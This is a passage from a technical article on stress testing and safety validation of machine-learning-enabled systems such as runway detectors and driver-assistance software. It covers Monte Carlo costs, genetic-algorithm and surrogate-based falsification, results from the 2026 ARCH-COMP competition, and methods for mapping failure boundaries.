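# Stress testing safety-critical machine-learning systems with global optimisation and adaptive sampling

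## What is stress testing of a learning-enabled system meant to find out?

Stress testing means running a safety-critical system, such as an autopilot or a collision-avoidance system, in simulation under conditions that might make it fail. Engineers do this before the system goes into service, partly because real trials are slow and partly because some conditions are too dangerous to try with people on board. It matters most for learning-enabled systems, which are aircraft, cars and other machines with at least one component trained on data. Engineers can't work out when such a component will fail by reading its rules, because nobody wrote them down. It may work across almost all of its operating range and fail in a few small regions, which random tests can miss for a very long time. Stress testing therefore uses an optimisation algorithm, or a sampling scheme that adapts to earlier results,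 to choose the next condition to simulate instead of picking it at random.

Many researchers call this activity safety validation, which means checking whether a system does its job safely in the environment where people will use it. Engineers distinguish this from verification, which shows that the system meets its written requirements.

### A runway detector with two inputs

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that detects the runway in images from an aircraft's forward-facing camera. The network marks the runway's corners and draws a box around it, and an automatic landing system could use these to work out the aircraft's position.

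An image has a great many pixel values, and most combinations of them look nothing like a runway. The search therefore varies two numbers that describe the approach instead of individual pixels. These are the glide-slope angle (the steepness of the descent), from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The two ranges form a rectangle, and every possible test is a point in it. The flight simulator X-Plane turns each point into an image, the network processes the image, and the tester records whether the network found the runway.

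The network is the system under test. Moss and colleagues treated it as a black box, supplying inputs and observing outputs without using its internal weights. A failure is a violation of a stated safety requirement, in this case a missed runway. False alarms do not count, because the aircraft is assumed to be on its approach and there is always a runway to find. A failure region is a connected patch of the rectangle in which the network misses the runway, and the edge of the patch is a failure boundary. One network can have several failure regions that are far apart.

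Some points in the rectangle matter more than others, because aircraft rarely descend at 6 degrees. The operational distribution, p(x), describes how likely each condition x is in use. For the angle, Moss and colleagues chose a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about 95% of approaches between 2 and 4 degrees. For the distance, they chose half of a bell curve, highest at the runway, reasoning that detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer. They say that records of real flights could improve both modelling choices.

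A robustness score measures how far a test run was from failure, and it is zero or negative when the run fails. The runway detector in this study returns only a hit or a miss, so it has no such score. A tester could create one by measuring how much the network's box overlaps the true runway and subtracting the minimum overlap the landing system can tolerate. The score would distinguish a successful detection at 0.4 from one at 0.02, and a search could then move towards the weaker one.

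Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an aviation requirement that yields a score directly. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The value at each moment is the larger of the horizontal separation minus 500 and the vertical separation minus 100, and the robustness score is the smallest such value over the whole flight. If that smallest value occurs when the aircraft are 620 feet apart horizontally and 40 feet apart vertically, the two numbers are 120 and −60, so the score is 120 and the run passes. Corso and colleagues warn that such scores are awkward to optimise because they can change abruptly and because a quantity with large values can swamp the others.

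The test with two aircraft also differs from the runway detector test because it unfolds over time. The definitions stay the same, but the input x is now a whole sequence of disturbances, such as sensor errors or manoeuvres by the other aircraft, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the encounter.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks:

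- Falsification is the search for any input x on which the system fails.
- Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failing input with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation asks how probable it is that the system fails on an input drawn from the operational distribution. This is the integral of p(x) over all the failure regions together.

The three answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the distance to the runway doesn't matter, the angle is distributed as above, and the detector fails in a narrow band between 3.50 and 3.51 degrees and everywhere above 4 degrees. A falsification search that starts among steep approaches might return 6.5 degrees. That is a real failure, but approaches at least that steep have a probability of only around 10⁻¹² under the operational distribution. The most likely failure is at 3.50 degrees, where p(x) is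 about 4.5 times as high as at 4 degrees. Yet the narrow band contains only 0.5% of approaches, while the steep region contains 2.3%. An engineer who repaired only the most likely failure would leave more than four-fifths of the failure probability in place. An assessor would want the total failure probability, 2.8%, but that figure doesn't show the engineer which angles to repair.

Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability achieves all three tasks, since the estimation produces a collection of failures along the way. This is true only if the procedure does find failures, because a probability estimate alone doesn't identify any. Even then, the most likely failure in the collection is only the most likely one found so far.

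Structural engineers long used the most likely failure to estimate the probability of failure. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012) describes their first-order reliability method. The analyst rescales the inputs so that each follows a standard normal distribution, finds the failing point nearest the origin (the "design point"), and replaces the true failure boundary with a flat one through that point. If the point is at distance β from the origin, the estimate is Φ(−β), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −β. In the invented case, the nearest failure is one standard deviation from the mean, so the method gives 16%, while the true probability is 2.8%. Sudret notes that industrial problems seldom have a single design point.

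The tasks also differ in whether they need an operational distribution, p(x). Falsification does not need one, and it can be useful to a developer to provoke failures even in conditions that no pilot would fly. The other two tasks depend on p(x), so any error in it carries over to their results. Corso and colleagues connect failure probability estimation with acceptance and certification.

### What random testing costs

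The plainest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw n inputs from the operational distribution, simulate each one, and divide the number of failures by n. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling. Write p, without an argument, for the true failure probability. Each run is then a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p and has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. For a rare failure the absolute error means little, since an error of 0.001 is harmless when p is 0.2 and useless when p is 0.000001. So one divides the standard deviation by p, which gives the relative error:

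relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) rearranges this to give the number of runs needed, which is about 1/(pδ²) for small p and a relative error of δ. If the failure probability is one in a million and the tolerated error is 10%, the tester needs 100 million runs (1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.01)). At that tolerance, the tester has to collect about 100 failures, however rare they are. At one second per simulation, the runs would take a single computer a little over three years. Sudret mentions engineering models that take hours per run, and at one hour each the runs would take more than 11,000 years. Using more computers would shorten the wait but not reduce the total amount of computing.

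With 100,000 runs and a failure probability p of one in a million, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures, which makes the estimate zero. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts this as a substantial error because it measures error relative to p. The formula is not too pessimistic either. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) contains a proof that when the number of runs n is small compared with 1/p, the estimate almost certainly misses any fixed relative accuracy. Better analysis of the same tests cannot fix this, so the tests have to be generated another way.

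One strength of plain Monte Carlo, as Beck and Zuev point out, is that its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the shape of the failure region, even if that region is a fractal. A regular grid needs many more tests as inputs are added. With a hundred values for each input, two inputs require 10,000 tests, which is feasible. But Moss and colleagues suggest adding inputs such as roll angle, time of day and weather, and six inputs would require a trillion tests. Methods faster than Monte Carlo rely on assumptions or learned information about where the failures lie, and when these are wrong, their estimates can be worse than those from plain Monte Carlo.

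Often a test campaign ends with no failures, and the tester still wants to state a limit. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%, because any larger p would have made so clean a record even less likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A thousand clean runs support the claim that the failure probability is below 0.3%. Supporting a claim that it is below one in a million takes three million clean runs.

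A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same figure. Beck and Zuev treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible at first, then update on the results. After n runs without a failure, there is a 95% probability that p is below roughly 3/n. Corso and colleagues instead quote Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose result that would require about 1.8 trillion runs without a failure to establish a bound of one in a million. It requires far more runs because it does not account for how little outcomes vary when failures are rare, and those extra runs are unnecessary for a simple count of passes and failures.

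The 3/n rule holds only if the runs are independent, come from the operational distribution, and all use the same version of the system, so it does not apply to tests that an optimiser chose. Ten thousand guided tests without a failure may be much better evidence of safety than ten thousand random ones, or worse if the search got stuck in a small part of the search space, and one cannot tell which from the count alone. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the survey lists as an open problem how sure one can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

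### Why a proof does not settle the matter

Formal verification considers every possible execution of a system instead of sampling some of them. Its tools, such as model checkers and automated theorem provers, work on a mathematical description of the system and either produce a counterexample or prove that none exists. Corso and colleagues note that researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques. Moss and colleagues still called scaling to large networks a challenge in 2023.

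Verification is also difficult because the requirement on the runway detector concerns both the network and the world in front of the camera. Proving that the network never misses a runway would require a mathematical description of every image a runway can produce, in all light and weather. A proof based on an incomplete description would cover only what the description includes. Corso and colleagues also hold that for many such applications nobody can design a system that never violates its safety requirement. For those systems, the verifier returns a counterexample, which doesn't show how often the system will fail.

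### How the field took shape

Structural engineers used much of this mathematics first. According to Sudret, the field of structural reliability has studied since the mid-1970s how likely a structure is to fail when its loads, materials and dimensions are uncertain. Engineers in the field write a limit-state function, an older name for a robustness score, which is positive where the structure is safe and zero or negative where it fails. In the late 1980s they adopted importance sampling, which draws tests from a distribution where failures are more common and then corrects for the change. Subset simulation, which approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events, followed in 2001. They also learned to fit a surrogate model, a statistical approximation that is quick to evaluate, to a limited number of computationally demanding runs.

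Software engineers approached the problem as falsification, the search for an input that breaks the program. Search-based software testing treats the choice of a test input as an optimisation problem and uses a genetic algorithm or another general-purpose search method to solve it. The usual aim was to find faults, without estimating how often users would meet them. Around 2009 and 2010, control systems researchers worked out how to compute a robustness score from a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. Engineers could then search for failures in cars and aircraft as well, by using an optimiser to minimise that score.

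A 2021 survey by Corso and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* brought these lines of work together with path planning and reinforcement learning. The textbook on the subject, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification and failure probability, then formal methods and the monitoring of systems in operation. It was available as a free PDF by July 2025, and MIT Press has announced the printed edition for about 10 November 2026. It belongs to a series that began with Kochenderfer and Wheeler's *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019). *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a July 2025 talk at the programming conference JuliaCon, used "safety validation" and "stress testing" interchangeably. Three of the textbook's four authors also worked on the survey, and two of them on the runway study, so the common vocabulary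 owes much to one group at Stanford, and the same quantities have other names elsewhere.

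## How do metaheuristics search for failures?

A metaheuristic is a general-purpose search method, such as a genetic algorithm, that needs only the scores of the inputs it tries. Engineers use one for falsification by simulating the system on a few inputs, scoring each run, and using the scores to choose new inputs. They repeat this until a run fails or the computing budget runs out.

Metaheuristic search is worthwhile when there are too many inputs for a regular grid of tests. *Automated Testing of Autonomous Driving Assistance Systems* (Briand, 2018) describes tests of an emergency braking system in which nine inputs varied, including the fog, the shape of the road, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's position and heading. Every scenario needs a slow physics simulation.

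### Turning a requirement into a score

If the requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian, the obvious score is the smallest distance between the two during the run, minus the required safety margin. The search looks for the run with the lowest score.

Requirements about the order and timing of events need a more general recipe. Engineers write them in signal temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and compute the robustness score from the formula piece by piece:

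- A condition such as "speed below 120" has the value 120 minus the speed.
- "Always, between 0 and 20 seconds" takes the smallest value in that interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.
- "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of −A and B.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of a car with an automatic gearbox whose speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The search controls the throttle and the brake. Each run's score is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed during those 20 seconds. A run with a top speed of 112 scores 8 and passes, while a run that reaches 123 scores −3 and fails. The search tries to lower the score by finding pedal movements that make the car go faster, and it can do this without any model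 of the engine.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate inputs and improves it by selection, crossover and mutation. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a car, and half a second later the car starts to brake at 8 metres per second squared. Each candidate consists of the car's speed, v, in metres per second, and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. The car needs 0.5v + v²/16 metres to stop. The score is the pedestrian's distance minus this stopping distance, and a score of zero or less is a collision. A real tester would have no such formula and would need to run a simulation for every score.

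| Candidate | Car's speed (m/s) | Pedestrian's distance (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| B | 12 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| C | 16 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| D | 20 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

Selection picks the parents. In a tournament of two, the algorithm draws candidates in random pairs and keeps the one with the lower score from each pair. Suppose that A beats B, C beats D, and D scored lower than A. D is still eliminated, because it was paired with C. This randomness keeps some variety in the population.

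Crossover mixes the parents' inputs. One child, E, takes A's speed (8 m/s) and C's distance (30 metres). The other, F, takes C's speed (16 m/s) and A's distance (25 metres).

Mutation then makes small random changes. Suppose it leaves E alone and raises F's speed to 18 m/s. When the tester simulates both children, E scores 22, worse than either parent. F needs 29.25 metres to stop but has only 25, so it scores −4.25, a collision. Without the mutation, F would have stopped one metre short of the pedestrian.

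The algorithm keeps the best four of the six candidates (F, C, D and A) and starts the next generation from them. A tester who wants only one failure would stop here, after six simulations.

If the speed in this example can lie anywhere between 5 and 20 m/s and the distance between 10 and 60 metres, about 16% of all scenarios end in a collision. Random search would therefore also find one after about six simulations on average. Guided search has an advantage only when failures are much rarer than this.

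### What makes a search global

The simplest guided search is hill climbing. It starts at a random input, tries the neighbouring inputs, moves to the best one if that improves the score, and stops when no neighbour is better. It is a local search because it stops at the first local optimum it reaches, which may not be a failure.

A global search can reach any part of the input space from its current position. A genetic algorithm spreads its population over many places at once, and crossover can produce a child far from both parents. Simulated annealing follows a single candidate but sometimes lets it move to a worse score. It accepts a move that would raise the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature. The algorithm lowers T as the search goes on, so it accepts worse moves more readily early on and behaves like hill climbing towards the end. In the braking example,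 a move from candidate C to a speed of 14 m/s and a distance of 32 metres would raise the score from 6 to 12.75. The algorithm would accept this move about half the time at a temperature of 10, and about once in 850 tries at a temperature of 1.

"Global" describes where a search is able to go. It does not guarantee that the search will get there within a few hundred simulations.

Using the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score falls fastest, would be quicker, but testers usually cannot compute it. The score depends on the driving software, the graphics that feed its cameras and the physics of the car, and much of this is compiled code that returns no derivatives. The score also jumps where the software switches from cruising to braking, so it has no gradient there. A tester can estimate the gradient by changing each input slightly and rerunning the simulation, but with nine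 inputs each step needs at least nine extra simulations. Random variation between runs can also easily hide the small differences in score.

### Searching on several objectives

Engineers often look for failures that a single number describes poorly. In Briand's braking study, the search had three objectives: the pedestrian's distance from the car's field of view, the car's speed at the moment of collision, and the system's certainty that the object ahead was a pedestrian. The engineers wanted cases in which the system recognises a pedestrian with high certainty and brakes, but the car still hits the person at a fairly high speed.

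To add the objectives together, the engineers would have to decide in advance how many kilometres per hour count as much as one metre. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002, avoids that decision by comparing candidates using Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Suppose the testers in the invented example also prefer collisions at low speed, since a braking system should be able to avoid those more easily. The search now minimises both the score and the speed. A dominates B, because it has a lower score (17 against 25) and a lower speed (8 against 12). A also dominates E, which has the same speed and a higher score. C dominates D. Nothing dominates A, C or F, so they form the first front. Once the algorithm sets these three aside, nothing dominates D or E, so they form the second front, and B forms the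 third.

NSGA-II fills the next generation front by front. A, C and F go in, which leaves one place for D or E. The algorithm chooses between candidates on the same front by crowding distance, which measures how far apart a candidate's neighbours on that front are. Candidates in sparse parts of the front rank higher, and the two ends always rank highest. D and E are the two ends of their front, so either may survive. The search produces a set of trade-offs, from which the engineers can pick the collisions that worry them most.

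### Scores that mislead the search

All these methods rely on the assumption that a lower score means a failure is nearer. A flat score breaks this assumption. The runway detector that Moss and colleagues tested returns only a hit or a miss, so every successful detection has the same score. Each tournament is then decided at random, and the genetic algorithm becomes a computationally intensive form of random search.

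A misleading score can be worse than a flat one. For example, a search that minimises the distance between a car and a pedestrian might soon find pedestrians who walk along the kerb, half a metre from passing cars, and use up its budget moving them a little closer. The system never fails in these scenarios. The failures involve pedestrians who start 20 metres away and run into the road, and most scenarios similar to those have poor scores.

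Mixed units cause a similar problem. Another requirement on the gearbox model is that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four. Suppose the engine speed peaks at 3,400 and the car's speed at 20. The engine speed is 400 above its threshold, the car's speed is 15 below its limit, and the score is the larger of these numbers, 400. If the car reaches 34 instead, the score is still 400, so it doesn't guide the search towards higher car speeds. ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, avoids this by choosing which part of the requirement to work on, so it never compares engine speeds with car speeds.

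Some inputs, such as the type of perturbation, have no natural order either. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework that tests driver assistance by perturbing its inputs, ranks perturbation types by the strength of their effect before the search begins. Without the ranking, an evolutionary algorithm could not use the change from type 3 to type 4 to predict the effect of type 5.

### Replacing simulations with a surrogate model

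When one simulation takes hours, running even a few hundred takes too long. The tester can instead fit a surrogate model to the simulations already run and use the metaheuristic to search the surrogate.

ARIsTEO, another competition tool, runs the real model once and fits a simple surrogate to the recorded inputs and outputs. It then searches the surrogate for a failure, which takes almost no computing time, and runs the best candidate on the real model. If the real model fails too, the search ends. If it doesn't, the failure existed only in the surrogate, and the tool adds the new run to its data, refits the surrogate and tries again. If a simulation takes an hour and the search needs 1,500 evaluations, running them all on the real model would take about two months. With a surrogate, the search would take 21 hours if the twentieth candidate made the real model fail, counting the initial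 run.

A surrogate can also supply the missing gradient. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, describe NNFal, which trains a neural network to imitate the system and then applies existing algorithms for attacking neural networks.

When the surrogate predicts a failure that doesn't exist, the tester wastes one simulation, but the result improves the surrogate. It is much more dangerous for the surrogate to predict safety where the real system fails, because the search then avoids that region and no simulation corrects the mistake. In the 2026 competition, ARIsTEO needed an average of 8.5 simulations to break a requirement on second gear, against 74 for random search. On a requirement that limits the car's speed while the engine turns slowly, with free choice of input signals, ARIsTEO found no violation in any of its ten trials, while random search found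 one in all ten, after an average of 251 simulations. One remedy is to simulate where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain as well as where it predicts failure. This requires a model that provides uncertainty estimates, such as a Gaussian process.

### The falsification competition in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition in which research groups run their tools on the same simulation models. The 2026 report on falsification, published in July, covers eight tools. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, of at most 1,500 simulations each. The organisers included uniform random search for comparison and re-ran many of the reported failures through a separate checker.

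The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded on each of five requirements of the gearbox model. The numbers in brackets are the average number of simulations in the successful trials. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, guided partly by hints that engineers write for each requirement. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, which trains a network to choose the inputs. GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs based on the scores so far. These results are from the part of the competition that fixed the shape of the input signals.

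| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 | 10 (19) | 10 (83) | 10 (22) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) |
| First gear, once engaged, lasts 2.5 s | 10 (21) | 10 (86) | 10 (14) | 10 (41) | 10 (34) | 10 (36) |
| Third gear, once engaged, lasts 2.5 s | 10 (1.5) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) |
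| Car stays below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |

Guided search was clearly better in the first row. Random search found no failures in 15,000 simulations, which by the 3/n rule puts the failing share of the input space below about 0.02%. Two guided tools also found no failures in any run, even though one of them, ATheNA, was given a hint to press the throttle and release the brake. The failures probably lie in a corner of the input space where nearly every throttle value has to be high and every brake value low, and small random steps seldom reach it. GLLMPro found a failure on its first simulation. Its prompts kept the original signal names, and anyone who knows what a throttle does would begin with full throttle and no brake. The benchmark is also public and several years old, so it may have been in the language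 model's training data. A system with unfamiliar inputs would be a harder test.

Random search needed 1.5 simulations on average to violate the third-gear requirement, so roughly two-thirds of all inputs violate it and a guided method isn't needed. Random search was also faster than five of the seven guided tools that reported results on the first-gear requirement. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because no tool was better than all the others throughout.

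A system may still violate a requirement when every tool tried fails to find a violation, so such a result could mislead an assessor. In 2026, none of the tools that tried could break the requirement on a steam condenser with a neural-network controller. A year earlier, a tool called FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, had broken the same requirement in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average.

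Statistical claims that come with a search also need checking. Part-X, which divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions, gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of inputs that fail. For the second-gear requirement with fixed signal shapes, both ends of the interval were zero, even though Part-X had found failures in all ten trials. Random search needed 74 simulations to find a failure, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues published the intervals without analysing them in depth. Given this mismatch, a tester should compare any such interval with plain random sampling.

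### Studies of automated driving

The gearbox simulations are small compared with a full driving simulator, where a single test can take minutes. *Dynasto* (2026) first trains another vehicle by reinforcement learning to provoke the car under test, with checks that its own behaviour stays valid. It then uses a genetic algorithm to search for the starting positions from which this works best. On two driving systems in HighwayEnv, a simplified motorway simulator, it found over 22% more failure patterns than the baseline methods.

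After every software update, developers face the problem of finding situations in which the new version behaves differently from the old one. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*. They compared the original InterFuser, which drives using camera and laser data, with a version they had retrained on new data.

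The correct speed is hard to specify for every street scene, so the tests use metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the car's behaviour should change when the scene changes. For example, the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears ahead or the weather turns from sun to rain. Each test consists of a scene and a change to it. The tester runs both versions of the software on the scene with and without the change, and measures how badly each version breaks the rule. The search looks for tests where these two measurements differ most.

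The search is "co-evolutionary", meaning that scenes and changes evolve in two separate populations. Each scene is paired with several changes, and its fitness is the largest difference it produces with any of them. The fitness of each change is calculated the same way. Higher fitness is better here, unlike the scores above. Splitting the problem this way leaves each population with fewer inputs to search.

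The search is constrained because a large difference may come from a strange scene that no driver will ever see. Yousefizadeh and colleagues recorded about 800 scenes while InterFuser drove through four simulated towns, and they measured how far each test lay from the nearest recorded scene. If that distance exceeds a set threshold, the algorithm divides the test's fitness by e^(6.66 × excess). A test 0.1 over the threshold keeps about half its fitness, and one 0.5 over keeps less than 4%. This penalty keeps the search near the recorded scenes but doesn't weight them by how often they occur, as an operational distribution would.

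Each method had 500 evaluations of about two minutes each, a population of five, and ten runs. The simulator is not fully repeatable, so any test that showed a marked violation was run twice more and the median was used. The co-evolutionary search reached a mean fitness of 1.55, random search 1.11, and a standard genetic algorithm 1.01. The largest differences they found were, in the same order, 3.80, 2.35 and 1.95.

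The standard genetic algorithm found milder differences than random search, perhaps because a population of only five candidates can quickly fill up with near-copies of its best member. But it generally found more distinct tests than random search. When the researchers counted only tests that were very different from one another, it also found more than the co-evolutionary method, except at the highest levels of severity. A large difference does not necessarily mean the update is faulty, because the fitness counts improvements and deteriorations alike.

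Briand's braking study, from the previous decade, is an early example of a search guided by a model learned from its own results. His group simulated an initial set of scenarios, labelled each as critical or not, and fitted a decision tree, which splits the input space by simple rules such as "the pedestrian moves faster than 7.2 km/h". NSGA-II then searched inside the branches with the most critical scenarios, and the group refitted the tree to the results. This found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than NSGA-II alone. In his example, the share of critical scenarios rose from 21% of the first 1,200 to 42% of 3,367. The braking system had not changed. The share rose because the search concentrated on regions with more critical scenarios, so the share of guided tests that fail can't be used as a failure probability.

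### What a fair comparison requires

Most claims that a search method outperforms others come from its designers. To judge such a claim, a reader first needs to know whether the methods had the same budget, counting every simulation used to prepare them. Corso and colleagues report that the most successful tool in the 2019 competition needed only one simulation on some problems, but this was "after training", which also used simulations.

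The 2026 competition had similar gaps. The FlexiFal team chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error. ATheNA's engineers studied the inside of each model to write their hints. The count for GLLMPro leaves out the information about cars already in the language model. Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because its main optimiser had to share 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model, ten of them for the gearbox, while other tools could use 1,500 for each. In the co-evolutionary driving study, all methods had 500 evaluations, but the settings specific to the new method came from additional pilot runs. Even a stated budget may need checking, since *PerturbationDrive* gives a default population of 75 over 50 generations and "up to 7,500" evaluations, twice the product of the two numbers.

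Every method also needs several runs from different random seeds, because one lucky mutation can decide a search. Fixing the seed, as *PerturbationDrive* does, makes a run exactly repeatable but doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds. Comparisons also have to include the runs that find no failure. On a requirement about the gap between two cars in a convoy, ATheNA found a failure in one of ten trials and ForeSee in eight, although their successful trials took similar numbers of simulations on average (557 for ATheNA and 523 for ForeSee). If each unsuccessful trial used its full 1,500 simulations, ATheNA used about 14,000 simulations per failure found and ForeSee about 900.

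Finally, comparisons should always include random search, with the same inputs and ranges as the other methods. By the 3/n rule, 1,500 random simulations have a 95% chance of finding a failure if 0.2% of the input space fails. At that budget, a better method can save time when the failure region is larger than this, but it will rarely find failures that random search would miss. The way testers describe the inputs can determine whether the failure region is large enough for random search to find. Random search broke the first-gear requirement in only one of ten trials when tools could vary the shape of the pedal signals, but in all ten when the shape was fixed.

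Shared software makes such comparisons easier. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) provides a common test bench for the driving simulator CARLA, with one scenario format that existing search methods can use and a separate interface for the driving system. Researchers can then change the search algorithm and keep everything else the same.

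## How is the extent of a failure region mapped?

A search that returns 500 failing tests may have found only one fault. In the invented braking example above, every collision happens because the pedestrian steps out closer than the car's stopping distance. The collisions form a single failure region, so 500 of them are hardly more useful to an engineer than five. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, warn that a slight change to a failing input often produces another failure from the same fault. Even failing inputs that are far apart may have the same cause.

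Testers therefore group failures before counting them. *Dynasto*, the motorway study, first removes near-duplicates, using a distance threshold that the researchers set by comparing about 100 scenarios by hand. It then turns each remaining failure into a sequence of events, such as one car drawing level with the other, and clusters the sequences. Two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets can count as one failure mode. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) groups failures by their principal components, the main patterns of variation among them.

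*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets two goals for analysing a failure: to reproduce it in similar runs, and to avoid it with as small a change as possible. The engineer needs to know how far the failure extends to meet either goal or to set an operating limit. In the braking example, the boundary shows that the car must stay below 16 metres per second where a pedestrian may step out 24 metres ahead. It also shows that halving the half-second delay before braking would cut the stopping distance at that speed to 20 metres. That repair would not fix a separate failure region in which, say, the camera misses pedestrians at dusk, so the engineer also needs to know how many regions there are.

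### Searching for the boundary itself

Falsification looks for the lowest score, which usually lies deep inside a failure region. A search for the boundary must instead reward closeness to it. DeepJanus, an early boundary-search tool by Riccio and Tonella, looks for pairs of similar inputs where the system passes on one and fails on the other.

Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, objected that such a pair can lie far from any useful boundary. If 2% of the tests in a mostly safe region fail for no regular reason, the region still contains many such pairs. Their method, MLCSHE, searches for places where the share of failing tests crosses a chosen threshold.

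Sharifi and colleagues applied it to Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the simulator CARLA. The car was required to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. They replaced the output of Pylot's obstacle-detection neural network with invented detections of up to two obstacles, so they did not test the network itself. Eleven values describe each obstacle: its type, the times when it appears and disappears, and the edges of its box in the image at both times. Another seven describe the scenario, including the weather and the curve of the road, so each test has 29 inputs.

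The resulting boundary separates safe and unsafe combinations of scenario and detector behaviour. It still applies after developers retrain the detector, but not necessarily after they change the rest of the driving software. A safety monitor could use it to recognise a dangerous combination on the road and switch to a fallback, such as stopping on the hard shoulder. However, some of the invented detections may be ones no real detector would produce.

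Like the co-evolutionary search of Yousefizadeh and colleagues, MLCSHE evolves two populations, in this case ten scenarios and ten detector behaviours, and scores each candidate by its best pairing. The first generation tests all 100 pairs. Later generations pair each candidate with an archive from the other population, containing that population's best candidate and up to two random ones that differ enough from the best.

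The algorithm calculates the fitness of a pair in four steps:

- It collects all simulated tests within a set distance of the pair and finds the share that failed.
- It computes a 95% confidence interval for that share.
- It takes the end of the interval that lies further from the threshold, and measures the gap.
- It divides the gap by the largest gap possible, so that fitness runs from 0 (on the boundary) to 1.

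Sharifi and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 5%. Around one input, the estimated share of failures is 10%, give or take 5 points. The end of that interval farthest from the threshold is 15%, a gap of 0.10, so the fitness is 0.10/0.95, or 0.105. Around another input, the share is 50%, give or take 10 points. The far end is 60%, so the fitness is 0.55/0.95, or 0.579. The first input has the lower fitness and is closer to the boundary. Using the far end of the interval penalises places with few tests, where the estimated share could easily be wrong.

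In the experiment, the threshold was 10% and each method had about 1,300 simulations of roughly five minutes. The table shows how many distinct boundary points each method found, averaged over ten runs. Points count as distinct if they are more than 20% of the largest possible distance apart.

| Required fitness | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
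| Below 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| Below 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| Below 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

MLCSHE found the most points except under the strictest condition in the table, where only the genetic algorithm found any. The confidence interval partly explains this. A point needs roughly 160 simulated tests around it to get a fitness below 0.05, and over 4,000 to get below 0.01, which is more than three times the whole budget. The genetic algorithm concentrates its tests in a few places, so it can meet a strict condition there. Random tests with 29 inputs rarely have close neighbours, so random search would probably have scored badly even if some of its tests lay on the boundary.

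The comparison also favoured MLCSHE a little, because Sharifi and colleagues tuned its settings on two benchmark problems but used standard values from the literature for the genetic algorithm. MLCSHE was still finding new points when the budget ended, so its map of the boundary was incomplete.

### When failures are random

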